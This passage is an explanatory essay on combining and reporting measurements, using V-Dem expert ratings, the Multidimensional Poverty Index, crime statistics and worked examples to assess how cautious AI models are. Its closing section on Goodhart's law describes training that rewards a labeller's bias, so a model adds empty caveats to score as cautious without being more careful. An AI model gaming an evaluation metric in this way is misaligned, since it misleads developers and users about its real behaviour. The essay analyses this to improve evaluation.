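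V-Dem's model can estimate experts' thresholds only if they rate some of the same cases, but most experts know only one country well. V-Dem therefore asks some to rate a second country, and since 2016 it has also asked experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. Researchers could do the same for value labels by writing answers that each show a set amount of caution, translating them, and checking how much caution an answer must show in each language before each labeller applies the label. Language models have an advantage over country experts as labellers because each model can read every conversation.

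V-Dem's model also counts an unbroken run of identical ratings as one observation, to avoid overstating how reliable its experts are. Many northern European countries have had perfect scores since the Second World War, and if every year counted as a new observation, experts who gave the same score year after year would look very reliable. A value study has the same problem if it runs the same labeller on many near-identical conversations.

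Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that where few experts rate more than one country, the model can't separate an expert's strictness from a government's bad conduct, so it gives something close to the average rating. They also report that an earlier, more conventional version pulled such countries' scores towards the middle of the scale. It lowered the Netherlands' score for 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that the country was free from political killings.

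Another weakness, which matters more for AI, is that a model of this kind estimates an expert's reliability largely from agreement with the other experts. If two labellers from one developer made the same mistakes, the model could rate both as reliable and discount a third labeller that was right.

V-Dem publishes each estimate with a range that covers 68% of the probability, and treats a difference between two estimates as real when their ranges do not overlap. This standard is fairly loose, because if two estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, their ranges will fail to overlap about 16% of the time even when the true values are the same.

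### Poverty: an index with disputed weights

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index adds up weighted deprivations without trying to find a hidden cause behind them. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, split equally among their indicators. Child mortality and malnutrition count for 1/6 each, and each of six living-standard indicators, such as a dirt floor, counts for 1/18. A person is poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least a third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer. Its dimensions and weights still come from the older Human Development Index, according to the UN's development agency (UNDP, 2025).

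Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director, criticized those weights when the index came out, in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index* (2010). A child's death has a weight of 1/6, the same as three living-standard indicators at 1/18 each. Ravallion asked how anyone could hold that a death equals having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bike or car. He argued that market prices provide weights for adding up what a household consumes, but no theory provides weights for combining deaths and floors. He preferred separate measures, which would also allow better data, because the index needs every indicator for the same household and so has to take them all from one survey.

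Sabina Alkire, who co-created the index, replied the next day in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby* (2010). She accepted that the weights are value judgements but saw this as a strength, because anyone can see them, dispute them and recalculate the index with different weights. She also pointed out that if 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, separate figures can't show whether the same families suffer both.

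Her own example shows how much information the total can leave out. In Kenya, 96% of Masai were poor, and those who were poor were deprived in 62% of dimensions on average. For the Somali, the figures were 88% and 67%. Multiplying these rounded figures gives about 0.60 for the Masai and 0.59 for the Somali. Alkire ranks the Somali as poorer, so the order depends on rounding. An aid agency would need the separate parts, which differ clearly. The Somali had more deprivation in education and child mortality, and the Masai had more in nutrition and living standards.

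Alkire and Ravallion both have a point, and they are closer than their exchange suggests. In *Multidimensional Poverty & its Discontents*, Alkire recommends that multidimensional indexes supplement single measures instead of replacing them. Ravallion's objection still matters because choices that look technical can decide who counts as poor. For example, the World Bank now has its own index, which also gives each of three dimensions a third of the weight. One dimension is income or consumption, and it has only one indicator, so anyone below $3.00 a day counts as poor on the whole index.

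A headline total can also change for reasons unrelated to people's lives. WAM's *Rise in poverty is 'a wake-up call for the world'* (2026) reports that the UN index counted 51.5 million more poor people than the year before. Nearly 16 million of that increase came from updated population estimates for 95 countries with no new survey. The rest came from 13 countries with new data, and is partly due to differences in which indicators the surveys covered.

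### Crime: two counts side by side

Crime statisticians in England and Wales use two main sources and keep them separate. The Crime Survey asks a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. It can't count murders, because the victims can't answer, and it leaves out shoplifting because it interviews households. Police records include both but miss crimes that nobody reports.

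Police figures also depend on what officers record. In 2014, inspectors found that forces were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them. Recording then improved, and recorded violence more than doubled over the following years, while the survey showed no comparable rise. An average of the two would have shown a rise in violence half as large as the one in the police figures, which neither source supported.

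Statisticians therefore usually rely on the survey for trends in common crimes such as theft, and on police records for rare, serious ones. Conversation labels and scenario tests complement each other in a similar way. If labels show no change in caution but a test of dangerous requests shows a large drop, a developer should report both results, because averaging them would understate the drop where caution matters.

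### Combining three estimates of one gap

Sometimes several methods do estimate the same quantity, and combining them is reasonable. In this invented example, three methods estimate how much more cautious model A is than model B when they give everyday advice in chat. All three use the same scale, in standard deviations:

| Method | Gap | Standard error | Weight from sampling error alone | Weight after allowing for bias |
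|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on 20,000 conversations per model | 0.38 | 0.01 | 98.6% | 41% |
| Test of 200 scenarios per model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 33% |
| Human ratings of about 90 answers per model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4% | 26% |

The standard way to combine such figures is to weight each by 1 / (standard error)². The labels get a weight of 10,000, the scenarios 100 and the ratings 44. The scenarios and ratings therefore have almost no effect on the weighted average, which is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.01.

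That result assumes sampling is the only source of error. If it were, three estimates would differ by this much only about once in 500 studies. Something else must also be making them differ, such as a labeller that counts long answers as cautious.

Suppose, then, that each method also has a bias of its own. Researchers don't know its size or direction, but expect biases to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.20. The weight becomes:

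weight = 1 / (standard error² + 0.20²)

For the labels, this is 1 / (0.0001 + 0.04), or about 25. The scenarios get 20 and the ratings 16. The combined gap is then:

(25 × 0.38 + 20 × 0.10 + 16 × 0.05) / (25 + 20 + 16) ≈ 0.20

Its standard error is 1 / √61, or 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45. Model A is probably more cautious, but the evidence no longer rules out that the models are equally cautious.

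The labels no longer dominate because a large sample reduces only the first term in the brackets. Nearly all of their variance is now the 0.04 from bias. With 100 times as many conversations, their variance would fall from 0.0401 to 0.040001, and the combined result would still be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.13. Adding a fourth method with a separate bias would reduce the standard error far more.

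The result also depends on the assumed bias of 0.20. With a bias of 0.10, the combined gap would be 0.25 with a standard error of 0.07, clearly above zero. With 0.40, it would be 0.18 with a standard error of 0.24. Researchers can estimate the bias from how much the methods disagree beyond what sampling error explains, and a common meta-analysis formula gives 0.19 here. But three methods are too few to estimate precisely how much methods vary in general, and a 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0.06 to 1.1. It's better to report the result for several plausible values of the bias than to choose one.

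The calculation also assumes that each bias is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. If earlier checks suggested that answer length adds about 0.10 to the labelled gap, researchers should reduce that gap from 0.38 to 0.28 before combining the measures, which would lower the combined gap to 0.16.

Measures of disagreement between the three methods cannot reveal a bias they all share. Suppose model A writes longer answers, and the labeller, the scenario scorer and the human raters all mistake length for caution, adding 0.15 to every estimate. The estimates would stay as far apart as before, but removing the bias would leave a gap of only 0.05. Researchers can add an allowance for a shared bias, but they have to base its size on outside evidence, such as a test with padded answers. An allowance with a standard deviation of 0.10 would raise the standard error from 0.13 to 0.16.

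### When to report a profile

Combining results into one number is defensible when the methods estimate the same thing on the same scale and disagree only about as much as their errors would produce. Lawlor and colleagues declined to average their results on breastfeeding because the results did not meet that condition. The results for models A and B may not meet it either. If the scenarios contain more serious risks than everyday conversations do, both figures could be right, and the models would differ mainly on minor matters.

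A profile, meaning a separate score for each part, is also better when plausible weights change the ranking. Take another invented pair:

| | Answers with a needed warning | Deletions with a request for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% | 40% |
| Model D | 45% | 70% |

With equal weights, D scores 57.5 and C scores 50. If warnings get three quarters of the weight, C leads by 55 to 51.25. C takes the lead once warnings get more than two thirds of the weight, and the data can't be used to determine whether they should. A company that wants a chat adviser should choose C and one that wants an agent to tidy its files should choose D, so a single caution score would mislead one of them.

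Some readers will still ask for a total. A developer can give one, as long as it prints the parts and the weights beside it. Whichever form the result takes, readers need five pieces of information, which this template fills in for models A and B:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | When giving everyday advice in chat, model A expresses more caution than model B. |
| Methods | Labels on 20,000 conversations per model; 200 scenarios per model; blind human ratings of about 90 answers per model. |
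| Expected bias of each | Labels: too wide, if A writes longer answers. Scenarios: too narrow, if both models recognise a test. Ratings: too wide, for the same reason as labels. |
| Agreement found | All three favour A, but only the labels clearly exclude zero. They differ by more than sampling error can explain. |
| Remaining uncertainty | Gap of 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.45, if the biases are independent with a standard deviation of 0.20. A shared effect of length could make the true gap smaller. No evidence on tasks with tools. |

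Researchers should write the first three rows before they see any results. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a method as biased because its result is unwelcome.

### When a measure becomes a target

All of this assumes that models stay fixed while researchers measure them. But developers also use measurements to change models, which can make a good measure worse.

Donald Campbell, who helped to devise the multitrait-multimethod matrix, warned in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote it in a later,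 shorter form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

In 2013, statisticians noticed that crime recorded by the police was falling faster than a survey of victims suggested for comparable offences. They could notice this because officers had no way to influence what victims told the survey's interviewers. A parliamentary committee concluded the next year that numerical targets had encouraged police forces to misrecord crime. If the statisticians had merged the two sources into one index, the growing gap between them would have been much harder to see.

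An AI model's score can become misleading without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one labelled most cautious. If half of the variance in scores between versions comes from real caution and half from labelling error, the chosen version will score about 1.9 standard deviations above average. On average, only half of that lead will be real, because the developer has also selected for errors that raise the score. Training directly on the score can be worse than selection. If the labeller gives higher scores to answers with caveats, training can keep adding caveats long after they have stopped giving readers any useful warning.

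Kearns describes related problems with ability tests. Models sometimes see the test questions during training. Research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, also found that developers' selective reporting had distorted the comparisons.

Anthropic suggests comparing a model's value profiles before and after release to flag unexpected shifts, and looking for links between profiles and problematic behaviour that could help improve Claude. Using the axes to flag shifts does little harm. But if a developer keeps a training change because it moved the model towards caution, then makes another change and checks again, the axes have become a training target.

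Developers should therefore keep at least one method out of both training and the choice between versions. Holding back only some conversations is not enough, because a labeller that reads those too will reward the same empty caveats. The reserved method should have different causes of error, as a program that counts confirmations before payments would, and its scenarios should stay private so that they don't end up in training data.

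Holding a measure back from training has a drawback, because a measure good enough for the final check would probably also be useful for training. One compromise is to train on several methods with different faults, so that training doesn't consistently reward any single fault, and reserve another method for the final check. The final check also becomes less informative with repeated use. A developer that rejects ten versions because of it and releases the eleventh has selected on that check too. Developers should record how often they use the check and replace its scenarios regularly, or have an outside group run it and report only whether a model passed.

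The developer can then learn from comparing the trained and reserved measures. If training raises labelled caution by 0.30 and blind raters also find more useful warnings, the model has probably become more careful in chat. If the raters find only longer answers, the developer has only trained the model to score higher with the labeller.
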